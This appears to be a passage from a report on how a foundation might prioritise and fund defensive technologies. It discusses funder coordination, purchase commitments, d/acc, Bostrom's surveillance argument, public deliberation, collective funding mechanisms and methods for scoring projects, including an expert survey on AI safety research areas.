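The unilateralist's curse applies to funders too, because a harmful project can get funded if just one of them misjudges it. Sandberg suggests pooling information to make people's estimates more accurate, and a simple model shows how much this could help.

Suppose ten funders each estimate a project's value. Their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A harmful project has a true value of −1 and a good one +1. Each funder supports a project if its estimate is above zero. The table gives the chance that each project goes ahead under three rules.

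| Rule | Harmful project | Good project |
|---|---|---|
| Any one funder can go ahead | 82% | Almost 100% |
| All ten have to agree | Almost 0% | 18% |
| The ten average their estimates | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Giving every funder a veto stops harmful projects but usually blocks good ones too. Averaging the funders' assessments works far better, because independent errors mostly cancel. Averaging can't remove a mistake that all the funders make, but comparing assessments takes little effort.

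A grant brings a technology into use soonest, relative to when it would otherwise arrive, if nobody else will pay for the project. But the lack of other funders also gives the lone funder more reason to think it has made a mistake. With ten funders, the most optimistic one overestimates a project's value by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. The lone funder can resolve this by learning why the others declined. If they found a mask factory boring, it can go ahead, since at worst it wastes its money. If they thought a vaccine project would publish a method for helping viruses evade immunity, it should not act alone, because publication can't be undone.

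### Getting people to use it

Moulange complains that researchers often release an AI tool for biology, announce that it will speed up vaccine development, and never check whether vaccine developers need it. He recommends confirming that the intended users want the tool, giving them early prototypes, and measuring whether their work improves, ideally in randomised trials with expert defenders.

Some defences protect people without any action on their part. Cleaner air protects everyone in a room, whereas a mask protects its wearer only if it fits and stays on. Suppose a mask blocks 90% of exposure when worn properly, 40% of people wear one, and they wear it properly half the time. Masks then block 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 18%, of all exposure. Air filters that remove only half the exposure, but run in 60% of the places where people catch the disease, block 30%.

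These automatic defences still depend on a building's owner to buy and replace the filters, and a sensor that nobody maintains will eventually stop working without anyone noticing. But a funder has to persuade thousands of owners, usually only once, rather than millions of occupants every day. Defences that need training, such as respirators that have to seal against the face, are more practical for hospital staff than for the public, because an employer can train staff and check that they use the equipment correctly.

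People need to consent to a vaccine only a few times, and it then protects them for years. But a vaccine's success can undermine that consent, because people who have never seen the disease have to take the benefit on trust. Pielke recalls in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix* that the United States had almost 58,000 polio cases in a single year in the 1950s and none by 2000. A defence against a pandemic that has never happened faces the same problem from the start.

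It is easier to get people to use a protection that is part of the original product. Sandberg quotes a maxim from security engineering, "Security should be built in, not bolt-on", and warns that safety features added late often achieve very little. This can give funders a deadline. A safeguard for a new laboratory machine may be worth funding before manufacturers settle on a design, but worth much less two years later.

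### Grants, prizes, purchases and mandates

How a funder pays should depend on what is blocking the technology.

| Instrument | What has to happen before money is paid | Who bears most of the loss if it fails | Obstacle it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | A team proposes the work | The funder | Unsolved science or engineering |
| Prize | Someone passes a stated test | The competitors | A clear goal with no obvious route to it |
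| Advance purchase commitment | A supplier delivers usable products | The supplier | Too few buyers or factories |
| Mandate | Nothing, since the law requires use | Makers or users | A working product that people don't adopt |

A prize attracts people the funder has never heard of, but they need their own money to compete, and the winner may have no reason to manufacture anything. An advance purchase commitment gives the firm a reason to manufacture by paying for each unit. Suppose a firm has to spend $300 million on a vaccine with an even chance of success. To break even on average, it needs at least $600 million if the vaccine works. A promise to buy 100 million doses at $6 each would provide that, ignoring production costs. If the vaccine fails, the funder pays nothing. The promise has to be legally binding, because once the firm has spent its $300 million, a buyer who is free to renegotiate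 can push the price down, and a firm that expects this won't invest.

The main test of such a commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to top up the price of doses for poor countries, and in return suppliers agreed to charge no more than $3.50 a dose in the long run. In 2020 the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported that the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

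The commitment did not save all of those lives, because some children would have got the vaccine anyway. The better evidence is a comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment and took years longer to catch up with global coverage in the same countries. The two vaccines differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. It also provides little evidence about whether such commitments speed up invention, because companies had nearly finished developing the pneumococcal vaccines for richer markets and the commitment mainly brought forward factories and deliveries.

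The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 with a budget of more than $10 billion. According to Sarewitz, the programme supported the underlying science, late-stage trials, manufacturing capacity and supply chains, and guaranteed a market for vaccines. Moderna received nearly $1 billion for development and a $1.5 billion order for 100 million doses. Pfizer took no development money from the programme, but received a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable only if its vaccine succeeded. Regulators authorised both vaccines in December 2020, a week apart.

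The development money may have made a difference even though Pfizer did without it, because Pfizer was a much larger company than Moderna and its partner BioNTech had a grant from the German government. Nobody knows exactly how many months the programme gained, since we can't observe what would have happened without it, and both vaccines drew on many years of earlier research. The clearest gain came from overlapping the stages, with factories preparing doses before the trials had finished. A government could justify that risk because each month of the pandemic did so much harm. Outside a pandemic, the foundation would have to decide whether it could afford to build several factories and use only one.

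Mandates are cheap for the funder and can create a market quickly. Some of the policies behind solar power's growth required electricity suppliers to get part of their supply from renewable sources. But mandates depend on the people who carry them out, and the US military was reluctant to install locks on its nuclear weapons. Mandates are most promising when only a few organisations have to comply and an inspector can check that they do. Screening DNA orders is a plausible candidate, because the company pays for the screening but everyone benefits. A foundation can pay for the software, tests and technical standard that a legislature would need before passing such a law.

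## Whose values decide what counts as important?

Every ranking of protective technologies includes value judgements, so two funders can agree on all the evidence and still fund different projects. For example, researchers can measure how many dangerous orders a DNA screening law stops, but they cannot determine by measurement whether a small laboratory should have to pay for everybody's safety.

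### Where value judgements enter

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers only events at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. With 8 billion people, 15% is 1.2 billion deaths, so Covid-19 would fall far short. He chose a threshold high enough that preventing such an event might justify drastic political change. *Introducing def/acc at EF* (2024), by Matt Clifford, co-founder of the start-up investor Entrepreneurs First, includes a much wider range of harms, listing cybercrime and the loss of a shared sense of reality alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A fund using Clifford's list might start with a company that detects fraud, which a fund using Bostrom's threshold would not support.

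A funder also has to decide how much future people matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one defence would save 1 million people alive today, on average. Another would lower the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, which would save an average of 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive today. If the funder counts only people alive today, the first defence is better. But if extinction would also prevent 800 billion future lives, and the funder counts those equally, the second defence saves about 81 million lives on average. Even if the funder counts each future life for only 1% as much as a present one, the second defence is better, because it saves the equivalent of 1.6 million present lives.

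Concern for people alive today can be a reason both to speed up medicine and to delay weapons. Bostrom points out that these people are already dying of old age, so someone who cares mainly about them may see slower medical progress as a serious loss. He also observes that many people would prefer an unavoidable catastrophe to happen after they and their loved ones have died.

Liberty and privacy raise a similar problem. Suppose pandemics carry a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. An anonymous sensor network would cut that risk by 40%, and a network that also records everyone's location would cut it by 50%. The location records would therefore lower the annual chance of catastrophe by a further 0.1 percentage points. Epidemiologists can check that figure, but they have no special authority on whether the reduction justifies recording everyone's location.

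Finally, the people who benefit from a defence may not be the ones who pay for it. If people are supposed to stay at home after a sensor alert, a salaried worker may lose nothing while an hourly worker loses a week's pay. A foundation that ignores this will overrate the sensor, because people who can't afford to stay at home will go to work. Even if everyone stays at home, a foundation may think the arrangement unfair and decide to pay for lost wages.

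### Disagreements about facts and about worth

Funders often argue about values when they really disagree about facts, or the other way round. A simple test is to ask each funder what evidence would change their ranking. If one opposes the location records because she thinks they would barely slow an outbreak, a good trial could change her mind, but a trial would be a waste of money if she would oppose them however well they worked.

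Many disputes mix predictions with value judgements. Someone may say that a government will abuse the records, which is a prediction, and also that even a small chance of abuse is unacceptable, which is a value judgement. The foundation should ask for the two separately. It could have each adviser estimate the chance of abuse within ten years, then ask how large a chance they would accept in return for the extra protection. Forecasters can help with the estimate, but their expertise doesn't give them the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable.

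### Buterin's answer

Buterin set out d/acc in *My techno-optimism*, a November 2023 essay. He argued that technology brings enormous benefits and that delaying it is harmful, but that AI deserves unusual care. He complained that too many plans to save the world involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" (quoted in Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet). He developed the programme further in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025).

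A technology must shift the balance towards defence without giving more power to a central authority. Buterin thinks these two requirements belong together because decentralised and democratic societies do best when defence is easy. When defence is hard, he expects a period of war followed by rule by the strongest.

He explains the programme by describing what happens without each of its three commitments. Without the commitment to defence, people spread powerful technology widely and hope for the best. This may prevent one group from ruling everyone, but a catastrophe could still happen at any time, and somebody may take permanent control by offering protection from it.

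Without the commitment to decentralisation and democracy, people rely on a central authority that may itself be the source of the danger. Buterin cites Covid-19, saying that research funded by several governments may have caused the pandemic, that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and that coercive rules produced a lasting political backlash. The first claim is unproven, and the second is better evidence for his point because an error by one trusted body can mislead people everywhere.

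Without the commitment to acceleration, people try to slow technology down. Buterin objects that slowing it down gives up its benefits and lets whoever cheats get ahead. He accepts that restraint can work in some cases, such as nuclear non-proliferation so far, but doesn't think it can work forever.

The 2025 essay also adds an axis from "survive" to "thrive". Buterin argues that the tools people need to survive are often similar to those that improve ordinary life. Solar panels and batteries support economic growth and provide power when a central grid fails. This matters for setting priorities because people have a reason to buy and maintain such tools between disasters. An air filter that also reduces colds and hay fever is more likely to be running when a pandemic starts than one kept in a warehouse.

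For the foundation, d/acc is most useful for choosing between versions of the same technology. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which people carry pocket air testers, hospitals everywhere can make a vaccine from open-source instructions, and most buildings already filter their air. People share their test readings using cryptography that limits what anyone can learn about them. No authority orders anyone to stay at home, but 60% of people follow the basic advice and the outbreak dies out. A government network that sent every reading to a ministry might detect the virus just as quickly, but it would fail the second test.

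### Objections to d/acc

Decentralisation can remove one of defenders' advantages. In Clancy's model, large organisations lose their head start over small groups if everyone gets the tools at once. A funder therefore can't fully pursue both differential access and equal access for the same tool.

Buterin's partial answer is to build tools that are naturally better at protecting than at destroying. That works for masks and air filters, which barely help an attacker, so everyone can have them. It is less convincing for protein-design software, which can help with both vaccines and pathogens. Gitcoin, which funds open-source projects, recommends in *d/acc ecosystem funding defensive technology* asking whether a product would still be defensive if it succeeded, or whether attackers would take it over.

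Bostrom raises the deeper problem that an adequate defence may not exist. Changing the order in which technologies are developed gives us more time, but he argues that it can't by itself solve a danger where destruction keeps its advantage over defence even once technology is fully mature. Buterin's programme depends on such dangers being rare. Neither can prove his case yet, and they disagree here about facts rather than values.

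*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a forum post, questions whether the programme would last. It favours leaving future generations with incentives to build protective technology over leaving them a culture of building it, because people may abandon the culture once it requires sacrifices. Buterin acknowledges that incentives are a problem because avoiding central control makes many ordinary business models harder, which is one reason he works on new ways to fund public goods. The criticism he found most compelling was that powerful AI may arrive before the defences do, and he responded by discussing legal liability and a way to pause AI hardware.

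Buterin also doesn't say how to weigh the two tests against each other. He describes centralisation as a spectrum, but not how much extra protection would justify a little more of it. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make all synthetic DNA, instead of anyone being able to buy a DNA synthesis machine. This would favour defence but centralise power, so a follower of d/acc would still have to judge whether the protection is worth the centralisation.

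### Three other standpoints

Longtermists hold that improving the very long-run future is a central moral priority. In practice, they tend to rank technologies by how much they reduce existential risk, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's potential. Bostrom's principle also starts from these risks, although in the 2019 paper he extends it to lesser catastrophes. The advantage of this view is that it gives weight to future people, who can't vote or donate now. Its weakness is that the future may be so large that a guess about extinction outweighs good evidence about anything else. A longtermist funder should therefore be especially suspicious of a project whose value depends entirely on a tiny probability that nobody can check.

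Responsible innovation is an approach to research policy that starts with who should choose, and it gives the public a say in what research is for as well as how to make it safe. In a well-known version from 2013, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten wanted researchers and funders to anticipate consequences, examine their own assumptions, include the public and change course in response. Under this approach, the foundation would ask people about their aims before it drew up a list of sensors and masks, and might learn that they would rather have sick pay than either.

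A British geoengineering project shows how this can work. The team planned to pump water through a hose to a balloon a kilometre up, to test equipment that might one day spread particles to cool the climate. An independent panel asked for more discussion with the public and other interested groups, and the research councils postponed the test in 2011. The team cancelled it in 2012, partly because of a dispute over a patent application. The review gave people a chance to question the project's aim before any test took place, but we can't tell from the outcome whether cancelling was the right choice.

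From a national standpoint, a technology's priority depends on what it does for one country and its allies. Moulange quotes Clifford, who describes def/acc (his name for defensive acceleration) as building "the infrastructure for the future where our values win". It is unclear whose values "our" refers to. In the Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For*, Clifford says that Britain can be a force for good in shaping AI, but also that he wants as many people as possible to have abundance and real freedom to shape their lives. He could mean liberal values that people in any country might share. Clifford advised the British prime minister on AI until summer 2025 and now leads international affairs at the AI company Anthropic.

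Others make the national case more explicitly. In Sovereign AI's *24 months*, a British minister argues that AI will respect "our values" only if some of the leading companies answer to Britain. In her speech *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, the minister Liz Kendall announces £500 million for British AI companies and presents work with like-minded nations as a source of strength. CNAS (2026), a Washington research organisation, describes a competition of values with authoritarian countries, notably China, Iran and Russia.

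A national government's priorities are often the easiest to act on, because it has money, legal powers and voters who can remove it. Moulange recommends the UK's Strategic Defence Review as the first place to look for priorities, and takes his own focus on chemical and biological defence from it. But a government may undervalue protection for foreigners, even though a virus that spreads abroad will probably reach its own people. It may also fail to see how its defences look to a rival. Missile defence is one of the defences that can most easily provoke a larger threat, yet Clifford gives it as an example when calling better defensive technology "close to a free lunch".

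### Continuous surveillance as a test case

In a 2019 paper, Bostrom asks what would happen if someone discovered an easy way to cause mass destruction. He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make devastation extremely likely unless they greatly strengthen policing or global governance. He regards the hypothesis as an open question.

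If one person could destroy a city with common materials, the threat of punishment would not be enough, because a few people would act even if they were certain to be caught. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do this, which is over 8,000 people worldwide. The police would have to stop them beforehand. He therefore imagines a "freedom tag", a device that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. Software looks for suspicious activity and alerts officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 a person a year.

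Partial surveillance would do much less against this danger than it might seem. Suppose there are 8,000 would-be attackers, and nobody knows how many it would take to devastate civilisation. The number is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, and so on up to 8,000. If surveillance stops all but one in k of the attackers, it reduces the risk by a fraction

log k / log 8,000.

Stopping half of them reduces the risk by only about 8%, consistent with Bostrom's rough estimate of 5% or 10% for halving the number of such people. Stopping 99% reduces it by about half, and stopping 99.9% by about three-quarters. With ordinary terrorism, where each attack does separate harm, stopping half the attacks would prevent about half the harm. So the case for watching everyone all the time applies mainly to the most extreme weapons, and a partial system would take away a lot of privacy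 for little protection against those weapons.

If the system wrongly flagged one person in 10,000, it would flag about 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for each real attacker. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up innocent people in that proportion. But the support of a frightened public wouldn't show that the policy was right.

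To compare the standpoints, let p be the chance that such a danger arises and causes devastation without surveillance, and let e be the fraction of that risk that surveillance removes. Let t be the chance that surveillance leads to a lasting tyranny that would not otherwise happen. If D is how bad the devastation would be, T how bad the tyranny would be and L the everyday loss of privacy, surveillance is worthwhile if

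p × e × D > t × T + L.

The quantities p, e and t are matters of fact, though very uncertain, while D, T and L also depend on values. Suppose, ignoring L, that p is 5%, e is 60% and t is 2%. If tyranny is as bad as devastation, surveillance is worthwhile, because p × e is 3%, which is more than 2%. If tyranny is twice as bad, surveillance isn't worthwhile, because 3% is less than 2 × 2%, or 4%. But someone who thinks tyranny is twice as bad and puts t at only 1% would support surveillance, because 3% is more than 2 × 1%.

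Surveillance could prevent the worst disasters, but it could also enable a tyranny that never ends. Such a tyranny would ruin humanity's future, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. A pandemic that killed 1.2 billion people would be horrific, but civilisation could probably recover. A longtermist may therefore reject surveillance as a defence against a danger of that size, even if someone who cares only about people alive today would accept it. The longtermist may reconsider if the danger could cause extinction.

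Bostrom gives no overall verdict on surveillance. He says his argument is one reason to strengthen it, in proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and that other considerations might outweigh this reason. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* complains that critics often miss how conditional Bostrom's claim is. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. If he is right, the hypothesis is less likely to be true and the case for surveillance is weaker for everyone.

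By Buterin's tests, the freedom tag belongs at or near the bottom of the list. It may favour defence against lone attackers, but it gives enormous power to whoever runs it, and Buterin uses it as his example of extreme central control. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency" as a partial remedy. Several independent bodies would have to approve the system's operation, and each official would see only the information they needed. This would make t smaller, though Bostrom says its chance of working in practice needs further study.

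Someone who favours responsible innovation would not rank the system until the public had debated whether to have it. But there may not be time for a debate once the danger is discovered. Bostrom warns that the system could be needed within hours or days, so he considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He accepts that this creates a risk of oppression even if nobody intends to switch it on. The debate would therefore have to happen before construction, while people could still refuse the system, and cover who could activate it and how it would be turned off again.

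How a government ranks a defensive technology depends heavily on who controls it. The government might value surveillance of its own territory, which also helps with ordinary crime, and refuse a system that foreigners could run or read. But a single unmonitored country could be enough for an attacker, and Bostrom says that other states would have grounds for complaint against a country that refused monitoring, even if its aim was to protect its citizens' privacy. A country with a constitutional right to privacy would then have to give up some of the privacy it wanted to defend.

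### Projects that several standpoints favour

The foundation can look for projects that people favour for different reasons, so it doesn't have to settle these disagreements before it spends anything. The table gives rough judgements of how people with each standpoint would rank four such projects.

| Project | d/acc | Longtermist | Responsible innovation | National |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner indoor air | High | Fairly high | High if occupants want it | Fairly high |
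| Open-source vaccine instructions | High | Mixed, since some methods could help attackers | Depends on public debate | Mixed, since rivals benefit too |
| Background checks in high-risk laboratories | Medium | High | Medium, with a right of appeal | High |
| Continuous surveillance of everyone | Very low | Depends on the risk of lasting tyranny | Low without public consent | Low if foreigners have access |

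Cleaner air does well because it needs little central control, gives attackers almost no help and has everyday benefits. Bostrom also lists air filtration as work to promote, and recommends starting with limited measures such as background checks and better tracking of key materials.

People who agree on a project may still disagree about its terms. Everyone might support air sensors until a ministry asks for the readings, so a foundation should settle who owns the data before it pays for the sensors. Looking for agreement also disadvantages projects that matter enormously from one standpoint and little from the others, such as a shelter meant to prevent extinction. The foundation can set aside part of its budget for these projects, as long as they do no serious harm from another standpoint.

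### Asking the public

In a deliberative panel, ordinary people, often chosen at random, hear from experts and discuss a question before making a recommendation. Panels are best suited to value judgements, such as how much privacy to give up for an extra 0.1 percentage points of safety. Forecasters should estimate the size of the safety gain, because randomly chosen citizens have no advantage in making that estimate.

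A small panel can also misrepresent the public by chance. If 60% of the public opposes location records, a random panel of 25 has about a 15% chance of starting with a majority in favour. With 101 people, the chance falls to about 2%. The foundation could run two panels separately with the same briefing. If they reach opposite conclusions, the result probably depends more on who was selected than on what the public would think after reflection. Even two large panels that agree may neglect foreigners and future people, so someone should be assigned to present those groups' interests.

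Public priority setting goes further by letting people affected by a problem rank research questions. In Britain, the James Lind Alliance brings together patients, carers and clinicians to agree on the most important unanswered questions about a health condition. In 2015, Sally Crowe and colleagues found that these priorities included far fewer drug treatments than the trials researchers were running. This is good evidence that researchers and patients want different things, so asking patients adds information. It doesn't show that funding the patients' priorities leads to better health. The process is also harder to apply to pandemic defence, because nobody has lived through the particular disaster that the defence is meant to prevent.

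How a question is asked can affect the answers as much as who is asked. Buterin cites a study in which people said they would pay roughly $80 whether that would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. A panel equally insensitive to scale would value preventing a million deaths about as much as preventing 100 million. The foundation can check for this by giving similar groups different death tolls and comparing their answers.

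### Collective funding

Buterin would rather spread the decision among many people than leave it to a committee. He has worked on *quadratic funding*, in which a central pool tops up small donations. If donors give a project c₁, c₂ and so on, the project should receive a total of

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)².

If 400 people give $1 each to an air-quality app, the formula gives it 400², or $160,000. If four engineers give $100 each to software that the app depends on, it gets (4 × 10)², or $1,600. Both projects raised $400, but the app gets a hundred times as much. If the pool is too small, the organisers scale the top-ups down. The formula rewards wide support, so one rich donor can't easily dominate unless that donor pretends to be many people.

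Buterin acknowledges the common criticism that this quickly becomes a popularity contest. Projects have to campaign for donations, and useful background work gets overlooked. That is a serious fault for protective technology, much of which nobody notices until it fails. The formula also leaves out future people, and people today who have no money to donate.

Retroactive funding pays projects after they have proved useful. The blockchain network Optimism lets a smaller group of experts choose the projects, which reduces the influence of popularity but, as Buterin says, makes personal ties with the experts more important. Pandemic defences pose a further problem, because a mask factory kept ready for a disaster that never comes may have been an excellent investment without ever proving useful.

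*Deep funding*, which Buterin described in 2025 as his latest attempt, replaces large questions with smaller ones. Jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a particular outcome, and by how much, instead of having to say what a project is worth to humanity. If jurors decide that an air filter did three times as much as an air tester to reduce infections, the filter gets 75% of the credit and the tester 25%. If other jurors decide that 40% of the filter's success came from an open-source fan design, the fan's designers get 0.75 × 0.4, or 30% of the total, and the filter's makers keep 45%.

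No jury could answer every such question about thousands of projects, so anyone can submit an AI model that fills in the missing comparisons. The organisers use the weighted combination of models that best fits the jurors' answers. Because each juror makes only a few comparisons, they have time to think carefully about them. But if the jurors all share a prejudice, the models that best fit their answers will reproduce it on a much larger scale.

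Deep funding also leaves the hardest value judgement to whoever picks the outcome. Jurors who compare how much projects contributed to "fewer infections" can't say whether privacy should count too. And because they mostly judge what existing projects have contributed, their answers offer limited help in assessing a proposal for something nobody has built.

Buterin gives sensible reasons for these designs but doesn't compare the projects they funded with the ones an ordinary grant committee would have chosen. A foundation could run such a comparison cheaply by giving a committee, a public panel and a deep-funding jury the same ten-year-old proposals, with the names removed, and seeing which group picked the ones that later worked. Participants might recognise some of the successes, so obscure proposals would be best. The results would show which group is best at judging whether a project will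 work, but not which is best at judging how much privacy is worth, because there is no record of right answers to that question.

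## How can candidate projects be scored and ranked?

A funder usually ranks projects in two stages. First it cuts down a long list with a few yes-or-no questions, because careful estimates take a lot of work. Then it compares what the remaining projects would achieve with what they would cost. The second stage gets most of the attention, but the first can eliminate good projects before anyone makes that comparison.

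### Cutting down a long list

In *Strategic innovation for European security*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations (2025) chose ten technologies that it thinks the European Union should invest in. It started from four fields: biosecurity, defence and deterrence, AI security, and climate security. Its staff interviewed more than 40 experts, including Ukrainian engineers and drone pilots, and drew up a long list of technologies. The Centre for Future Generations then did further research to check each technology against three questions:

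- Would it bring significant safety benefits to current and future generations in the EU?
- Is it advancing or growing fast enough to drive economic growth?
- Is the EU in a position to build it and capture its potential?

The question about growth makes sense for the Centre, which also wanted to make Europe richer, but the foundation should drop it. A fast-growing technology attracts investors, so a grant is less likely to bring it forward by much. The question about safety needs rewording, because it covers how much good a technology would do in total, and a funder needs to know how much good it would do to have the technology earlier. The question about the EU's position is worth keeping, because funders differ in what they can speed up. Governments, unlike foundations, can change procurement rules, for example.

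Screening rejects some good projects. Suppose reviewers answer each of three screening questions correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A project that deserves to pass all three has a 73% chance of passing, so a list with 20 such projects would lose about five. Reviewers should therefore reject a project at this stage only if it clearly fails, and leave doubtful cases for scoring.

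Moulange proposes three steps for defensive acceleration. A government first picks an area that matters to its overall strategy and looks for technologies there that probably favour defence. It then develops those technologies before, or faster than, ones that favour attack or neither side. Finally, it carries out a plan it had already made for getting the defensive technologies to defenders.

He works through the steps for chemical and biological defence. Protein-design software doesn't qualify, because it helps people design vaccines and pathogens about equally well, and he thinks attackers already have the advantage in biology. He prefers microbial forensics, which can help investigators trace an engineered pathogen to the region or even the laboratory it came from. His claim that such tools give attackers no advantage may be too strong, since an attacker who knew how they worked could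 try to frame somebody else. But forensic tools clearly do better on this test than protein design.

Moulange recommends two questions from Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, for judging a technology before anyone builds it. How long would a major rival nation take to turn the technology into a weapon after learning about it? How long would a terrorist group with the resources of al-Qaeda in the 2000s take? These questions are better than asking whether a technology is "dual-use" because several people can separately estimate the answers in years.

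Because the steps follow a fixed order, a government that picks biology first would not notice if the best cyber security project were worth twice as much as the best biology project. It can avoid this by carrying two or three areas through to the second step. It should also ask about users well before the third step, since a few phone calls to vaccine developers take little effort and might rule a project out.

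### Five tests for a low-regret choice

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" the automation of AI research. In response, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, looked for policies that would be worth having even if the danger turned out to be small. Their report for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, says that any such policy should:

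1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
4. avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries;
5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse.

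The report recommends 23 measures that it says pass all five tests, in seven areas, including transparency, verification technology and resilience to attacks. Pass-or-fail tests don't rank the measures that pass, so a government with money for only three couldn't use the tests to choose which three.

The third test is the most useful for a foundation, but it isn't always right. Fist and colleagues adopted a low-regret approach partly because they weren't certain that the benefits of pacing AI outweigh its costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bold project is worth 10 units if the danger is real and −4 if it isn't, while a low-regret project is worth 6 if the danger is real and 2 if it isn't. At even odds, the low-regret project is better, averaging 4 units against 3. If the danger is more than 60% likely, the bold project is better. A funder who always insists on low regret is in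 effect assuming that the danger is never likely enough to justify a bold project.

The fourth and fifth tests cover side effects that an estimate of risk avoided per dollar tends to leave out. A foundation could use them almost unchanged, for example by asking whether a screening standard would put careful DNA companies at a disadvantage to careless ones, and who would control the body that enforces the standard.

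### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many philanthropists compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. These sound like loose virtues, but with the right definitions they multiply to give the good that an extra dollar does:

- **Importance** is the good done by solving 1% of the problem.
- **Tractability** is the percentage of the problem that people would solve with 1% more resources.
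- **Neglectedness** is the percentage that an extra dollar would add to the resources.

Suppose detecting new pathogens gets $200 million a year, and solving the problem completely would avoid 10 percentage points of risk. Solving 1% of it would then avoid 0.1 points. Suppose also that 1% more money would solve 0.2% of the problem. An extra $1 million is 0.5% more money, so it would avoid 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 points. If the field already got $2 billion a year and was equally tractable, the same $1 million would avoid only 0.001 points.

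In practice, people usually replace these quantities with scores out of five, and the multiplication loses its meaning. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) ranked areas of technical research on AI reliability and security this way, without a separate score for neglectedness. For areas from a list of 105, 53 experts rated their agreement with two statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The first was that solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. The area's "promise" was the product of its two average scores.

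Research on forecasting which new abilities AI models gain as they get larger ranked first, scoring 21.25 out of 25 (a mean importance of 5.00 multiplied by a mean tractability of 4.25). But only three experts had rated its importance and four its tractability. If one of the three had answered "agree" instead of "strongly agree", the area would have ranked third, and if that person had answered "neutral", it would have ranked sixth.

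The numbering of the answers affects the ranking. Research on how language models reason ranked just above research on evaluation methods, with 17.5 points to 17.4. If the same answers had been numbered from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the two areas would have swapped places. The scale also can't express large differences, because an expert who thinks one area matters a hundred times as much as another can give it at most five times the score.

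Scores also depend on how the questions are worded. The experts were asked about $10 million, and access control for AI systems scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, so its promise was low. A project that needs much more than $10 million to make much progress would be expected to score this way. O'Brien and colleagues list such areas separately for funders who can spend more or wait longer. A funder with a larger budget, such as $200 million, should ask experts about that amount.

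### How reliable are experts' rankings?

In the survey, the five areas where experts agreed most all involved evaluation, monitoring or detection. Experts disagreed most about how to put safety mechanisms into practice, and three of the ten most disputed areas concerned hardware and infrastructure security. This suggests that safeguards will be harder to rank than tests for danger, so the foundation should get more opinions on safeguards.

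These results are weak evidence about AI researchers in general. About one in ten of those invited took part, and 29 areas received too few ratings to rank. The survey also asked people to rate areas they knew well, so comparing two areas partly means comparing two groups of raters, who may favour their own subjects. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check for this because the responses were anonymous.

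Agreement among experts also doesn't show that they are right, because people with the same training can make the same mistake. Their answers about tractability can be checked, however, because the question concerned progress over two years. The survey closed in March 2025, so in 2027 somebody could look at which areas received about $10 million and whether they made the progress the experts expected. A funder could test its own reviewers in the same way by recording their predictions for every grant. It should also try to follow the projects it rejected, since otherwise it won't learn when it turned down a good one.

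### Adding and multiplying

Multi-criteria scoring is a way to compare projects that serve several aims. The funder scores each project against each aim, gives each aim a weight, and adds up the weighted scores. It then changes the weights to see whether the ranking changes.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's blind spots* illustrates why the weights matter. It estimates that by 2040 its ten technologies could save 220,000 lives a year in the EU, reduce annual economic risks by €150 billion and add €460 billion a year to GDP. It reports these figures separately, so combining them into a single score requires a monetary value for a life. The lives saved are worth €220 billion a year at €1 million each, less than half the gain in GDP, but €1.1 trillion at €5 million each, more than twice the gain. A higher value moves technologies that protect health up the ranking relative to those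 that promote growth, so the choice of value largely determines the ranking before anyone assesses a particular technology.

A criterion's weight also means little unless it is tied to a range of outcomes. "Safety matters twice as much as privacy" doesn't help a funder choose between two sensors that differ slightly in safety but enormously in privacy. A better question is how much extra risk people would accept to avoid a specific loss of privacy.

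Adding a project's scores is correct when they measure separate benefits, such as fewer deaths and higher incomes, but not when they measure conditions that must all be met for the project to work. Suppose a funder scores projects out of 10 for how well they protect, how surely they favour defence, how much a grant would speed them up, and how likely people are to use them. A mask that nobody will wear scores 10, 10, 10 and 0, for a total of 30, which ranks it above a decent air filter that scores 7 on everything, for a total of 28. Multiplying the scores gives the mask 0 and the filter 2,401, so the filter ranks first.

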